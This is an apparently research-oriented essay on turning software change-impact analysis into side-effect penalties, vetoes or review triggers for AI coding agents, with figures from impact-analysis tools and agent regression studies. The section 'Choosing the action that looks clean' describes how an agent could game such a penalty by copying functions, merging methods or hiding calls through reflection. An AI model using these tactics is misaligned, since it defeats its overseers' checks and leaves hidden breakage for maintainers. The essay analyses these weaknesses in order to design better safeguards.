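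Even a real link may be a poor reason for a penalty. If an agent changes the tax rate, the unchanged help page becomes wrong, and correcting it is part of the job. Penalizing the agent for side effects on the help page would discourage it from changing the tax rate, and perhaps from correcting the page afterwards. Co-change rules are more naturally used as a checklist of what else to update.

### Changes without a precedent

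History also has no evidence about changes that nobody has made. In the shop's history, tax → login has a confidence of 0, but this shows only that no commit changed both files. The cleo agent's history search had a similar limit because the decorators were added in the latest commit, so co-change mining would have had only one example. Some actions are missing from the history because they are dangerous. If programmers have always avoided deleting a certain configuration file, no commit records what happens when someone deletes it.

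One partial remedy, available in ROSE, is to treat a new constant as "something added to this file" and look for earlier additions to the same file. For commits that added or deleted something, this raised recall from 19% to 25%. Another, transitive rule mining, links A to C if A has changed with B and B has changed with C.

Kitabayashi and Kobayashi's tool, GitCF, also compares the wording of commits. It finds past commits that resemble the current one in the files they changed, their messages and the names in their code, then suggests the files those commits changed. In one real case, a programmer upgraded the Thrift library but forgot to update a version rule in another file. Transitive rule mining ranked that file seventh, but GitCF ranked it second, probably because it matched words such as "bump", "version" and "thrift" to earlier upgrades.

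Across 543 real omissions, GitCF's top ten suggestions included an overlooked file 40% of the time, compared with 32% for transitive rule mining and 15% for TARMAQ. Its advantage was greatest early in a project, when there were few commits to learn from. But it still needs an earlier commit that resembles the current one, and there may be none when someone makes a kind of change for the first time.

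### Learning which links carry a fault

Another approach is to learn from impacts themselves instead of from commits. LCIP, the algorithm in *A Learning Algorithm for Change Impact Prediction* (Musco, Carette and colleagues, 2016), starts with a call graph and gives each link a weight between 0 and 1, initially 0. It then learns from a set of artificial faults and the tests that each one broke. Whenever a fault in method m breaks test t, it updates every link on the paths between them:

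new weight = (old weight + p) / 2

Here p is the share of the faults in m that broke t. To make a prediction, LCIP searches the call graph as usual but ignores links with a weight below 0.2.

Suppose we introduce ten faults into mul, one at a time. Eight break testMul and one breaks testPow. For testMul, p is 0.8, and after eight updates the weight of its link to mul is almost 0.8. For testPow, p is 0.1, and a single update leaves the links on its path at 0.05. LCIP therefore predicts that the next fault in mul will break testMul but not testPow, which removes the false alarm in the original example. It still misses testOp, because there is no link to give a weight to.

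Musco and colleagues trained LCIP on nine tenths of a set of 6,000 artificial faults in two Java libraries and tested it on the rest. LCIP had a precision of 74% and an average F-score of 64%, compared with 52% and 45% for an ordinary search of the same call graph. Both had a recall of 85%. Another version of the paper's abstract, which covers 17,574 faults in seven applications, gives a precision of 69%, a recall of 79% and an F-score of 55%.

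The actual impact set in these experiments was the set of tests that failed, so LCIP learned about the effects of changes rather than programmers' habits. But it needs thousands of trial faults in the same program. It is also overconfident about links that no training fault has crossed. These links keep their initial weight of 0, so LCIP predicts that nothing will spread along them. An impact penalty based on these weights would therefore be lowest for the links with the least evidence.

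### Models that read code and requirements

Athena needs neither past commits nor trial faults from the program it analyses. In *Enhancing Code Understanding for Impact Analysis* (2024), Yan, Cooper and colleagues describe how it ranks methods in four steps:

1. Build a dependency graph that links methods if one calls the other or if they belong to the same class.
2. Use a language model trained on code to turn each method into a list of 768 numbers, so that methods with similar purposes get similar lists.
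3. Blend each method's list with those of its neighbours in the graph.
4. Rank all the other methods by how similar their lists are to that of the method about to change.

For the actual impact sets, Yan and colleagues used 910 bug fixes from 25 Java projects. Ordinary commits often mix a bug fix with unrelated tidying, so the researchers relied on an existing dataset in which people had labelled the purpose of each changed line. They gave Athena one method from each fix and checked whether it could find the others. Its top ten results included at least one of them 81% of the time, about 12 percentage points more than a simpler model that only compared the text of methods.

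Because Athena works from the current code, it can make predictions for a new project. But it measures similarity, which is the same in both directions, so it can't represent a one-way dependency. Like a call-graph search, it also can't distinguish two edits to the same method.

*DRILS* (Etezadi, Darif and colleagues, October 2026) takes a description of the change as input and works on requirements, the written statements of what a system should do. It first uses language models to replace vague references and add background information, so that each requirement makes sense by itself. For example, "the system" becomes "the Traffic Jam Assist (TJA) System". Two more models then read groups of similar requirements, the change request and a graph of dependencies between requirements. Each proposes an impact set with reasons and confidence scores, and a final model selects which proposals to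 keep.

On three sets of car-industry requirements with hand-labelled impacts, DRILS averaged 87.1% recall and 76.3% precision. Its F-score was 81%, or 77% without the dependency graph. An earlier language-model method scored 55% on the same data. A model that reads a description of a change can be applied to changes nobody has made before. However, these results don't show that it could predict what an edit to code will break, because a program can break without any requirement needing to change, and vice versa.

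### Why the scores cannot be ranked

Each tool's score measures agreement with a different standard of what counts as affected, so the scores can't be used to rank the tools, even though DRILS has the highest and ROSE one of the lowest.

Suppose a programmer changes the shop's tax file, updates the invoice file to match and corrects the help page, but forgets the refund file, whose test now fails. A tool had predicted that the change would affect the invoice, refund and report files. Its score depends on who decides what was really affected:

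| Standard | Actual impact set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other files in the same commit | invoice, help page | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Files whose tests fail | refund | 1/3 | 1 |
| Files a reviewer would want to check | invoice, refund, report, help page | 1 | 3/4 |

Every row has the same prediction and the same change. ROSE's and Athena's scores use the first standard, but Athena's exclude unrelated edits. LCIP's scores use the second standard, and Caprese's use something like the third.

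TARMAQ's results illustrate the problem. On Caprese's hand-made sets, an average of a third of its top five suggestions were correct. On GitCF's real omissions, 85% of its top-ten lists contained nothing correct. A correct suggestion in Caprese's sets was any function that might be worth inspecting, and there could be many of these. In GitCF it had to be a file that somebody had forgotten, and real omissions often involve only one.

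The scores also measure different things. Athena's 81% is the share of lists with at least one correct method in the top ten, so a list with one correct method and nine false alarms counts as a success. Scores also depend on the size of the parts being predicted. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that if a whole program were in one file, a tool that predicted changes to that file would always be right but useless.

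Comparisons are fairer within a single experiment, where every tool is tested on the same changes and judged by the same standard. In such comparisons, GitCF found more real omissions than TARMAQ, and LCIP predicted failing tests more precisely than an ordinary call-graph search. LCIP's result is more relevant to an impact penalty because it concerns behaviour. However, it comes from artificial faults, all of which broke something.

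## Converting an impact set into a penalty

The simplest way to turn a predicted impact set into a penalty is to give each part of the system a weight and add up the weights of the parts in the set:

penalty(a) = Σ w_i, summed over every part i in P(a)

The penalty for an action a is the sum of the weights w_i of the parts i in its predicted impact set P(a). The agent maximizes its specified reward minus λ times this sum. If every weight is 1, the penalty is the size of the set, so an edit that might affect twelve methods gets twice the penalty of one that might affect six.

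### A ready-made baseline

The baseline in the impact-penalty formula is easy to fill in. An impact set lists the parts of a program that may differ with and without the edit, so it already compares the action with doing nothing. If the agent leaves the source code alone, the set is empty and the penalty is zero.

When an agent makes several edits, the version at the start of the task is a better baseline than the version before each edit. Suppose the agent changes a function that 200 others call, notices a mistake and restores the old version. If every edit carries its own penalty, the agent is penalized for the 200 callers twice, and its penalty would have been half as large if it had left the mistake in place. With the starting version as the baseline, the penalty is zero, because the restored code is identical to it. This comparison is easy for code, because version control systems store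 every earlier version of a project. It brings back the incentive for offsetting, but a designer can prevent that by giving the reward only if the requested feature still works at the end.

### Two kinds of reachability

The size of an impact set is much less suitable as a measure of deviation. It reflects how far a change could spread through the graph (graph reachability), whereas the penalty Krakovna and colleagues proposed reflects which states the agent could still reach (state reachability).

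An action that affects many parts of a system can be easier to undo than one that affects few. If an agent edits formatDate, a function with 200 callers, a single command would restore the old version. But if it deletes the only copy of a customer's record, the record is lost, even though no other part of the system uses it.

| | Edit to formatDate | Deletion of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in the impact set | 201 | 1 |
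| Penalty with equal weights | 201 | 1 |
| Relative reachability penalty | at most 0.01 | 0.48 |

The bottom row uses a discount factor γ of 0.99. After the edit, the agent can undo it in one extra step and then reach every state it could have reached before, so no state's reachability falls by more than 0.01. For the deletion, suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe the world, including whether the record exists, and the agent can normally change any fact in one step. After the deletion, the agent can never again reach the half of the 1,024 possible states in which the record exists.

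With equal weights, the agent could delete 200 customer records for less than the price of one edit that it can easily undo.

State reachability isn't a complete measure of harm either. If the edit to formatDate goes live and puts the wrong due date on a day's invoices, the agent can restore the code but cannot recall the invoices. *Can You Undo It?* sets three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Version control meets the first condition, but sending the invoices violates the third. The paper also separates reversibility from severity, because an action can do serious harm before anyone makes up for it. The number of callers is therefore a useful rough guide to how much could go wrong before somebody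 reverses the edit.

It is unclear how well the size of an impact set predicts harm. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) compared how well an agent handled a later task starting from another agent's earlier change with how well it did starting from the developers' version. In 36 of the 336 cases where it succeeded with the developers' version, it failed with the agent's. The study found no association between the outcome and either the size of the earlier change or the number of dependents it affected, so it doesn't support treating size as a measure of harm. However, with so few failures it could have missed a weak association, and it measured later maintenance rather than immediate breakage.

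An impact set also doesn't show how likely each effect is. If the agent changes a detail of formatDate that only two of its 200 callers rely on, the penalty still counts all 200.

### The right total with the wrong contents

So far, the impact sets have been correct. With real ones, the definitions of precision and recall show how large a prediction will be. The number of correctly predicted parts equals recall times the size of the actual impact set, and it also equals precision times the size of the predicted one. Therefore:

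predicted size = recall × actual size / precision

If a change actually affects 10 parts, an analysis with a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.53 would predict 0.53 × 10 / 0.44, or about 12 parts. These precision and recall values are the midpoints of the averages that Cai and Santelices found for most kinds of change.

| | Number of parts |
|---|---|
| Predicted and affected | 5.3 |
| Predicted but unaffected | 6.7 |
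| Affected but not predicted | 4.7 |

A penalty of 12 is close to an impact of 10 only because the false alarms happen to make up for the misses. More than half of the penalty is for parts that the change doesn't affect, and almost half of the affected parts add nothing to it.

False positives stop making up for missed parts once some parts matter more than others. Suppose one of the 10 affected parts is a payments database with a weight of 100, and everything else has a weight of 1. The correct penalty is 109. The predicted penalty is about 111 if the prediction includes the database and about 12 if it doesn't. Severity weights are needed to distinguish a lost record from a reformatted date, but they make the penalty depend on whether the analysis finds a few important parts.

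This arithmetic applies average rates to a single change, but the ratio of predicted to actual size varies widely between changes. If it were always about 1.2, the designer could correct for it by choosing a slightly smaller λ. For single random changes, 52 of the 72 methods in Cai and Santelices' average prediction were false alarms, so only about 28% of all the predicted methods were correct, even though the average precision was 0.48. The two figures differ because average precision gives every change equal weight, while long predictions, which tend to be less precise, dominate the total.

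Ranking changes by predicted size can put them in the wrong order, especially when the old version of the program stopped early, as in a crash. In four of the eight programs Cai and Santelices studied, changes to versions that had stopped early had larger real effects than the other changes but smaller predicted ones. The table shows the average number of methods for three of those four programs.

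| Program | Other changes: predicted / affected | Changes after a short run: predicted / affected |
|---|---|---|
| BCEL | 266 / 36 | 193 / 486 |
| PDFBox | 158 / 77 | 73 / 292 |
| NanoXML | 81 / 18 | 34 / 82 |

Much of the impact of a repair like this is welcome, because it lets the rest of the program run. But a penalty based on these predictions would have been lower, on average, for the changes that affected several times as many methods.

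### Choosing the action that looks clean

An agent that minimizes predicted impact makes these errors worse, because it tends to choose actions whose effects the analysis has missed.

Suppose an agent is considering five ways to complete a task. Each would have one severe effect, and the analysis detects each effect independently with a probability of 0.53. It detects all five with a probability of 0.53^5, or about 4%. The other 96% of the time, it misses at least one, and the agent picks an action that appears to have no severe effect. The chance of at least one miss would be 47% with only one possible action and 99.8% with ten. An agent that considers more options is therefore more likely to find one whose severe effect the analysis misses.

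In practice, the misses would not be independent. If a framework calls a method without leaving a trace in the code, the missing link could hide the same effect from all five predictions. If the analysis always missed either all five effects or none, the chance of missing at least one would stay at 47%, so the true figure is probably between 47% and the figure for independent misses. With independent misses, keeping that chance to 5% over five actions would require a recall of about 0.99.

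This is a case of the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler described for business decisions in *The optimizer's curse* (2006). If people choose the option with the best estimate, the result will on average be worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. In one of their examples, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than estimated on average.

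The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. In the corrected figures from Smith and Winkler (2007), the expected disappointment falls to 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart and 0.07 when they are three units apart. An impact analysis would therefore mislead most when actions have similar real impacts, because its errors then determine which one looks best.

If the actions are equally harmful, it hardly matters which one the agent picks. A penalty that is too low causes harm when the agent compares an action with doing nothing or asking a person. All five actions in the example deserve a large penalty, which might have led the agent to stop. Instead, the agent compares doing nothing with an action whose penalty is wrongly close to zero.

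Training an agent on the penalty could even teach it to cause effects that the analysis misses. Instead of editing a function that 200 others call, the agent could copy the function and edit the copy. The copy has no existing callers, so its impact set is tiny, but the project now has two versions of the function to maintain. The agent could also merge ten methods into one so that they count as one part, or call methods through reflection so that the links disappear from the graph. It could learn to do this without any intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever lowers the penalty.

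### The nearest existing system

As of early December 2026, no published system appears to compute a penalty from change impact analysis and train an agent with it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied irreversible effects when evaluating language-model agents, and seldom when training them.

Several projects have parts of such a penalty. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), on rewards for coding agents, includes a rubric that grades whether an agent changed only what was necessary, avoided destructive operations and left its work easy to roll back. The grades do not come from a dependency graph. *Blast Radius* (Pitsane and Mogale, 2026) uses a dependency graph to find the files and functions that an agent's edits reach, and weights them by how much the code has changed. It turns the result into a signal for the person running the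 agent to save a checkpoint. The signal is not part of a reward.

The closest system is in *Software World Models*, where Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict which services or libraries a change will break. For training data, they made changes in small simulated systems of four to seven services, ran everything and recorded what broke. They ask the model for several predictions about the same change and use the share that include a service as the probability that the change will break it. Given several possible changes, the system picks the one predicted to break the fewest services. This is an impact penalty that counts every service equally, applied when the agent makes a decision instead of during training, with no task reward to set against it.

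Su and colleagues compared these rankings with rankings from an ordinary search of the dependency graph. Changes chosen by the graph search broke an average of 1.43 more services than the best available change, while those chosen by the model broke 0.59 more. A graph search gives every service a probability of 0 or 1, so it can't distinguish a service that tolerates a change from one that doesn't. The simulated graphs also left out some links to imitate gaps in real graphs, and 35% of the broken services were connected to the change only through those links.

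Their results also suggest that precision and recall are the wrong figures for judging a penalty. Across versions of the model, the F-score was only moderately correlated with the quality of the choices (−0.56, where −1 would mean that a higher score always went with fewer extra breakages). How often the model correctly predicted which of two changes would break more was a better guide, with a correlation of −0.93. Two predictors with the same F-score can also be useful for different things. When Su and colleagues added random errors to the true answers until they had the same F-score as the model, the altered answers led to better choices between changes but worse decisions about which services to update in advance.

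In a test that deducted 0.25 points for each broken service and 0.01 for each check, an agent that checked every service averaged 0.826 points, compared with 0.757 for one that relied only on the model's predictions. Checking everything still scored 0.780 when the deduction per check was doubled. The systems were small, so this may not hold for a company with thousands of services, but an agent that can easily run the tests should probably do so before it consults a forecast.

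### Penalty, veto or request for review

A designer could also use the same prediction to block an action outright or to ask a person about it, though which errors are acceptable depends on the use.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 100 would cause severe harm. An analysis flags harmful actions with the same recall of 0.53 and precision of 0.44 as before. (Those rates were for methods, so this is only an illustration.) It flags 120 actions, of which 53 are harmful and 67 are not, and it misses the other 47 harmful ones. Let every action be worth 1 point, let each harmful one also do 2 points of damage, and let a review cost 0.1 points. The flagged actions are then worth:

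- **With no intervention:** 120 − 53 × 2 = 14 points.
- **With a veto:** 0 points, because none of them goes ahead.
- **With a review of each:** 67 − 120 × 0.1 = 55 points, if the reviewer always decides correctly.

At this precision, a veto is worse than ignoring the flags. Blocking a flagged action is worthwhile only if the chance that it is harmful exceeds the action's value divided by the damage, which is 1/2 here. A review is worthwhile at any chance above 1/10, which is the points lost to reviewing an action divided by the net loss that the review prevents. If the damage were 10 points instead of 2, a veto would need a precision of only 1/10 and would be far better than ignoring the flags, though still worse than a perfect review. A veto therefore makes most sense for actions that could be disastrous or that the agent could easily do without. *POLAR* (2026), for instance, scores how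 far an agent could reverse each action and blocks those that score too low.

A penalty has the advantage when the agent has alternatives. If every flagged action is worth 1 point and carries the same penalty, the penalty blocks either all of them or none. But if a slower route would achieve nearly the same result, even a small penalty on the flagged action can make the agent switch, and a false alarm loses only the difference in value between the two routes. For penalties to steer the agent correctly, actions with worse side effects must get larger ones.

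| Use | Cost of a false alarm | Precision needed | Recall needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | A slightly worse route | Moderate, but similar for all the alternatives | Very high, because the agent favours whatever the analysis misses |
| Veto | The whole value of the action | High, unless the possible damage is much greater than the action's value | High, and higher still if the agent can keep trying other actions |
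| Review | A few minutes of somebody's time | Low, as long as requests are rare enough for people to read | High, because people may stop checking what the analysis doesn't flag |

The 47 missed actions go ahead whichever use the designer chooses. An agent that keeps trying after a veto will also find a clean-looking action as often as one that minimizes a penalty, which was 96% of the time in the earlier example. A reviewer can prevent this by looking at the whole task after the first flag, not just the flagged action.

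The number of approval requests can still be a problem. *Can You Undo It?* replayed recorded agent runs and found that its rules would have triggered 1,904 requests in 1,209 harmless runs, or about 1.6 per run. The rules also flagged all 29 harmful actions that the researchers could trace to an attack. A simpler rule that distinguished only reading from writing flagged 18 of the 29, with almost as many requests. Because this was a replay, it didn't measure how carefully people would have read the requests.

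Impact analysis could help ration people's attention, since most parts of a typical project have few dependents. *Assay* (2026) uses the reach of an edit to decide how much review it needs. In Axum, a web framework, a typical edit to one module could reach only 1.1% of the modules, but an edit to any of the most connected tenth could reach about 91% or more. A reviewer could look closely at edits to those few modules and skim the rest. But some edits will reach further than they appear to, because the graphs in *Assay* miss dynamic imports, reflection and generated code.

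### Repairing the penalty

Most of the obvious repairs add information that the impact set lacks. A penalty that accounts for both severity and likelihood would be:

penalty(a) = Σ w_i · p_i

Here p_i is the probability that the action affects part i. If each of formatDate's 200 callers has a weight of 1 and a 1% chance of breaking, the penalty for the edit is 2. If the deleted record has a weight of 50 and is certain to be lost, the penalty for the deletion is 50, so the deletion now gets the larger penalty, as it should.

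Designers need some basis for choosing the weight of 50, however. They could adapt the scales that several recent papers use to grade the severity of agents' actions. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) considers whether the environment offers a way to reverse an action, whether its effect reaches beyond the user's own data, and whether it gives somebody new access. These are properties of actions more than of software components, so a designer would still have to work out what each one implies for a component such as a database table.

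Adding up weights can also let many harmless items outweigh a few serious ones, which *Recursive Governance* (2026) calls the dominance problem. That paper gives a read-only query of internal data a weight of 0.5 and an irreversible action, such as a wire transfer, a weight of 5, so in a plain sum eleven queries would outweigh one transfer. Its solution is to cap the total. In an impact penalty, a cap would bring back the problem with relative reachability, where breaking a hundred vases is penalized hardly more than breaking ten. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) instead makes the weights rise steeply with risk, so that a plan with one irreversible action is never preferred to a short series of reversible ones. That works for short plans, but a change to a function with 10,000 callers could still outweigh almost anything.

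The probabilities could come from SENSA's response frequencies or from a model like Su and colleagues'. *Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software Artifacts* (2026) describes scores that take less computation. It divides one unit of impact among the dependents of a changed part, passes it on to their dependents, and reduces it at every step. The scores are useful for deciding which part to inspect first after a change. But they are not probabilities, and each part's score depends on how many others share the impact, so adding them up would be a poor way to compare changes.

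Calibration turns scores into probabilities by using records of past actions to adjust them until, for example, about 20% of the effects given a probability of 20% really happen. Su and colleagues tried this for an agent that checked the services it was unsure about and lost points for each check. Calibration raised the average result from 0.764 to 0.775 when each check deducted 0.01 points, but lowered it from 0.760 to 0.738 when each check deducted 0.02.

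Rare disasters are especially hard to calibrate for. Even after 300 similar actions without a severe effect, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. The records also come from actions that the agent chose before the adjustment. Once it chooses actions by their new scores, it may favour kinds of action that the records hardly cover.

Overman and Bayati adjust λ while the agent works. This can make the agent more cautious overall, but it can't correct errors in how the penalties rank actions. If the analysis misses every effect of an action, the predicted impact is zero, and so is the penalty at any value of λ.

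Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse does change that zero. They recommend Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what was already known about similar cases. Suppose edits of a certain kind affect four parts on average, and past results justify weighting the analysis and that average equally. A prediction of 12 parts then becomes 8, and a prediction of none becomes 2, so an action predicted to affect nothing no longer looks as harmless as doing nothing.

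The correction leaves the order of similar actions unchanged if every prediction gets the same weight. It is more useful if the weight depends on how well the analysis works for the code in question. In a module full of reflection, the right weight might be only 0.1. A prediction of no impact would then give a penalty of 3.6, more than the penalty for an edit with three predicted effects in well-understood code.

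## Impact analysis inside coding agents

Some coding agents already use impact analysis, though not as a penalty. A tool lists what an edit might affect, and the agent checks those places before it finishes.

An early example used the list to plan further edits. Bairi, Sonwane and colleagues (2023), in *CodePlan*, had GPT-4 make changes that spread through a whole project, such as moving to a new version of a library. After each edit, CodePlan compares the old code with the new, classifies the edit and follows only the dependencies that matter for that kind of edit:

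| Edit | What CodePlan revisits |
|---|---|
| Body of a method, without changing any object its callers can see | Nothing |
| Body of a method, changing such an object | The method's callers |
| Signature of a method (its name, inputs and type of result) | Its callers, the methods that override it and the method it overrides |
| A field | Code that uses the field, the constructors of its class, and the parent and child classes |
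| A new class | Nothing |

GPT-4 then edits each of these places, and each edit may add more places to the list. Five of the six test projects passed checks such as building without errors. None passed when GPT-4 got its list from the error messages of a build system or type checker. Those messages miss some effects that cause no error, such as a method starting to return False instead of True.

Current tools offer similar lists on request. CodeGraph, which *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes, has one command that lists everything that depends on a function and another that lists the test files covering a source file. *StateHarness* (2026) searches automatically when an agent changes a signature or deletes a file, but normally not when the agent edits only the body of a function. The edit that broke cleo's decorators seems to have changed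 only a function body, so StateHarness would probably not have run a search.

### How TDAD works

TDAD, which Alonso and colleagues published in March 2026, aims specifically at regressions. It works in four steps:

1. Parse every Python file and build a graph of the project's files, functions, classes and tests. The links record which code calls, imports, contains or inherits from which.
2. Link the tests to the code they exercise, mainly by file name. For example, test_foo.py goes with foo.py. If there is no exact match, TDAD shortens the test's name until something matches, and it uses the nearest directory to settle ties.
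3. Score the tests connected to each source file by the type of connection.
4. Write a plain text file that pairs source files with test files. The agent also gets about 20 lines of instructions to fix the bug, search the file for related tests, run them and repair any failures.

The score combines a weight for the type of connection with a confidence in the link:

score = 0.7 × weight + 0.3 × confidence

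For a test that directly exercises the changed code, the weight is 0.95 and the confidence is 1, so the score is 0.665 + 0.3 = 0.965. The other types score lower:

| Connection between test and changed code | Weight | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct test | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.965 |
| Dependency between whole files | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Chain of one to three calls | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.658 |
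| Import of the changed file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.485 |

If a test has several connections, only the highest score counts. TDAD treats scores of 0.8 or more as high priority and keeps at most 50 tests by default.

These scores are not probabilities, and they don't depend on what the edit does, just like the results of a call-graph search. That would be a serious flaw in an impact penalty, but it matters little here because the agent runs the tests and their results replace the predictions. A false alarm wastes the time it takes to run one test.

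### Two tasks behind the headline result

Alonso and colleagues tested TDAD on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues from popular Python projects. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open model they had compressed to fit on consumer hardware. They compared three setups: the agent's ordinary instructions, extra instructions to write tests before code, and TDAD's test map.

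| | Ordinary instructions | Tests first | Test map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches produced | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Previously passing tests checked | 9,245 | 8,040 | 8,536 |
| Of these, tests broken | 562 (6.08%) | 799 (9.94%) | 155 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 26 | 25 | 25 |

The paper's main result is the drop from 6.08% to 1.82%, a 70% reduction. The paper also concludes from the middle column that telling a small model how to work, but not which tests to check, is worse than telling it neither.

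The last row of the table is less favourable, because the share of patches that broke something rose slightly with the map, from 30% (26 of 86) to 34% (25 of 74). Alonso and colleagues argue that the number of broken tests matters more, because a patch that breaks 322 tests is much worse than one that breaks a single test. This is reasonable, but counting broken tests makes the result depend on a few very bad patches.

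In fact, it depends on two. Both come from astropy, a library for astronomy. Without the map, the agent's patch for the task astropy-13977 broke all 322 of the tests checked, and its patch for astropy-8872 broke all 80. Together they account for 402 of the 562 broken tests. With the map, the agent broke 12 tests in the first task and produced no patch for the second. Leaving both tasks out gives:

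ordinary instructions: (562 − 402) / (9,245 − 402) = 160 / 8,843 = 1.81%

test map: (155 − 12) / (8,536 − 322) = 143 / 8,214 = 1.74%

The 70% reduction almost disappears if we leave out the five tasks that the paper lists as severe. The rates are then 1.84% with ordinary instructions, 1.59% with tests first and 1.74% with the map. The bad result for writing tests first also depends on a few tasks, because four patches that failed every test account for 683 of its 799 broken tests. For two of those four tasks, the agent produced no patch in either of the other setups, so those two can't be compared.

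Dropping tasks after seeing the results is a little unfair to TDAD, because preventing rare disasters is a real benefit, and perhaps the main one a test map could offer. But two disasters are too few to show that the map prevented them. In astropy-13977, the test-first agent had no map and broke only 4 tests. A patch that fails all 322 tests has probably broken something every test needs, such as an import, in which case running any one test would have revealed the problem.

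The experiment also didn't include an agent told to run every test, or all the tests in the nearest folder, which would have been a useful comparison. Alonso and colleagues argue that running every test is too slow for large projects. That is true of some, but the full test runs in Musco and colleagues' ten Java projects took at most 6.5 minutes.

The map may have made the agent more cautious. With the map, the agent produced 12 fewer patches but solved only two fewer tasks, and Alonso and colleagues believe that it held back when the map indicated risk. An impact penalty is meant to encourage such restraint. However, the agent that wrote tests first produced almost as few patches without a map, so the longer instructions or the model's limited memory could also explain the drop.

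A second experiment used 25 tasks, another small model and a different agent program. With TDAD, the agent solved 8 tasks instead of 6 and produced 17 patches instead of 10. No patch caused a regression with or without TDAD, so this experiment can't show whether the map reduces side effects. The paper reports that 8 of 13 patches solved their task with TDAD, although it counts 17 patches elsewhere. With 17 patches, the success rate would be 47%, compared with 60% without TDAD. The extra patches suggest that the agent was using the map to find its way around the project.

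### How often current agents break things

The models in these experiments were far weaker than today's best. Stronger models cause fewer regressions, but they still cause many.

In *TensorBench*, Yan and Kjolstad (2026) gave agents 199 tasks in a numerical computing framework, where many features share internal code. Claude Opus 4.6 broke existing tests in 27% of tasks, and its successor, Opus 4.7, in 16%.

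Over longer projects, small risks add up. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains of 20 requests, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest regression rate (22.9%) and Kimi K3 the highest (42.8%), with GPT-6 Astra at 35.1%. If every request carried the same independent risk p, the chance of at least one regression in a chain would be:

1 − (1 − p)^20

A rate of 22.9% then corresponds to a risk of about 1.3% per request, and a rate of 42.8% to about 2.8%. These are only rough averages because real requests vary in difficulty, but an agent with risks this low can look reliable on single tasks and still damage a project within weeks.

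*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in maintenance tasks of up to 20 rounds. Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without a regression, and only two Claude Opus models managed more than half. For 12 of the models, regressions became more frequent in later rounds. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) reports that agents kept adding features at a steady pace while unrepaired regressions accumulated, until these affected later tasks and stalled the work.

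These rates can't be compared directly with TDAD's 1.82%, which is a share of tests rather than of patches or projects. About a third of the small model's patches in TDAD's experiment caused a regression.

*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found potential breaking changes in 3.45% of agents' patches on real projects, compared with 7.40% of people's. People and agents may have worked on different kinds of tasks, and not every potential breaking change breaks something, so this doesn't show that agents are more careful. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that agents' contributions that developers did not accept tended to be larger and to fail more automated tests than those they accepted.

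Some indirect evidence suggests that a list of tests would help a frontier agent. Cuadron and Gupta found that, for all but one model, the most common cause of failure was breaking behaviour that the request did not concern. When they told agents after a failed request only that verification had failed, the agents completed more chains, but the share of chains with a regression rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, presumably because agents that didn't know what was wrong changed code that already worked. For the two models they studied in more detail, naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of saying only that verification had failed.

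A test map can only list tests that might fail, though, not tests that have failed. It also can't include tests the agent has no access to, such as the hidden tests that exposed the regressions in these chains. To prevent such a regression, an agent would have to look at the dependent code or write a new test for it.

### Graphs for finding code

Most recent experiments with dependency graphs in coding agents measure whether the agent solves more tasks. *Code Isn't Memory* (Bhola, Krishnan et al., 2026) compared one agent, SuperCoder, with and without a code index, keeping everything else the same. The index let the agent search by meaning or keyword and look up the callers of any function. Across 91 tasks, each attempted three times with Claude Opus 4.7, the agent solved 50.4% with the index and 41.9% without it, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

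A task counted as solved only if every previously passing test still passed, so fewer regressions may explain part of the gain, but Bhola and colleagues don't report regressions separately. The call graph was also only one part of the index. In addition, they tested their own company's product. OpenCode, a rival agent that relies on ordinary text search, solved 45.3% of tasks, which was not clearly different from SuperCoder's result with the index.

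*How Should Agents See Code?* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested each type of graph separately. The experiment gave Claude Code, running on the small model Haiku 4.5, one type at a time on 253 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark similar to SWE-bench Verified but harder.

| Map | Tasks solved | Tokens used, compared with no map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | |
| Call graph | 46.2% | 26% fewer |
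| Dependencies between files | 49.4% | 23% fewer |
| Combined, with a tool for estimating a change's impact | 50.6% | 17% fewer |

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so using fewer makes a task cheaper. The maps saved the agent a lot of reading, but the differences in tasks solved are small enough to be noise. The agent solved 27 tasks without the call graph that it failed with it. In 22 of those failures, it edited the right files but got the fix wrong, a problem that knowing where to look did not solve.

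The maps were more useful when finding the code was the whole task. Given bug reports for the Linux kernel, the agent listed the faulty file among its top ten guesses 83% of the time with the combined map, compared with 72% without a map. But missing links also caused trouble here. One bug made a Wi-Fi card freeze when the computer went to sleep. The card's driver loaded its software without a direct call, so the call graph led the agent to the wrong files, while a plain keyword search put the right file first.

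Perhaps a language model could supply such links by reading the code. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) had a model list what each function calls, and a manual check found the lists accurate for 93% of functions. Impact analysis instead needs each function's callers, which are harder to find because they could be anywhere in the project.

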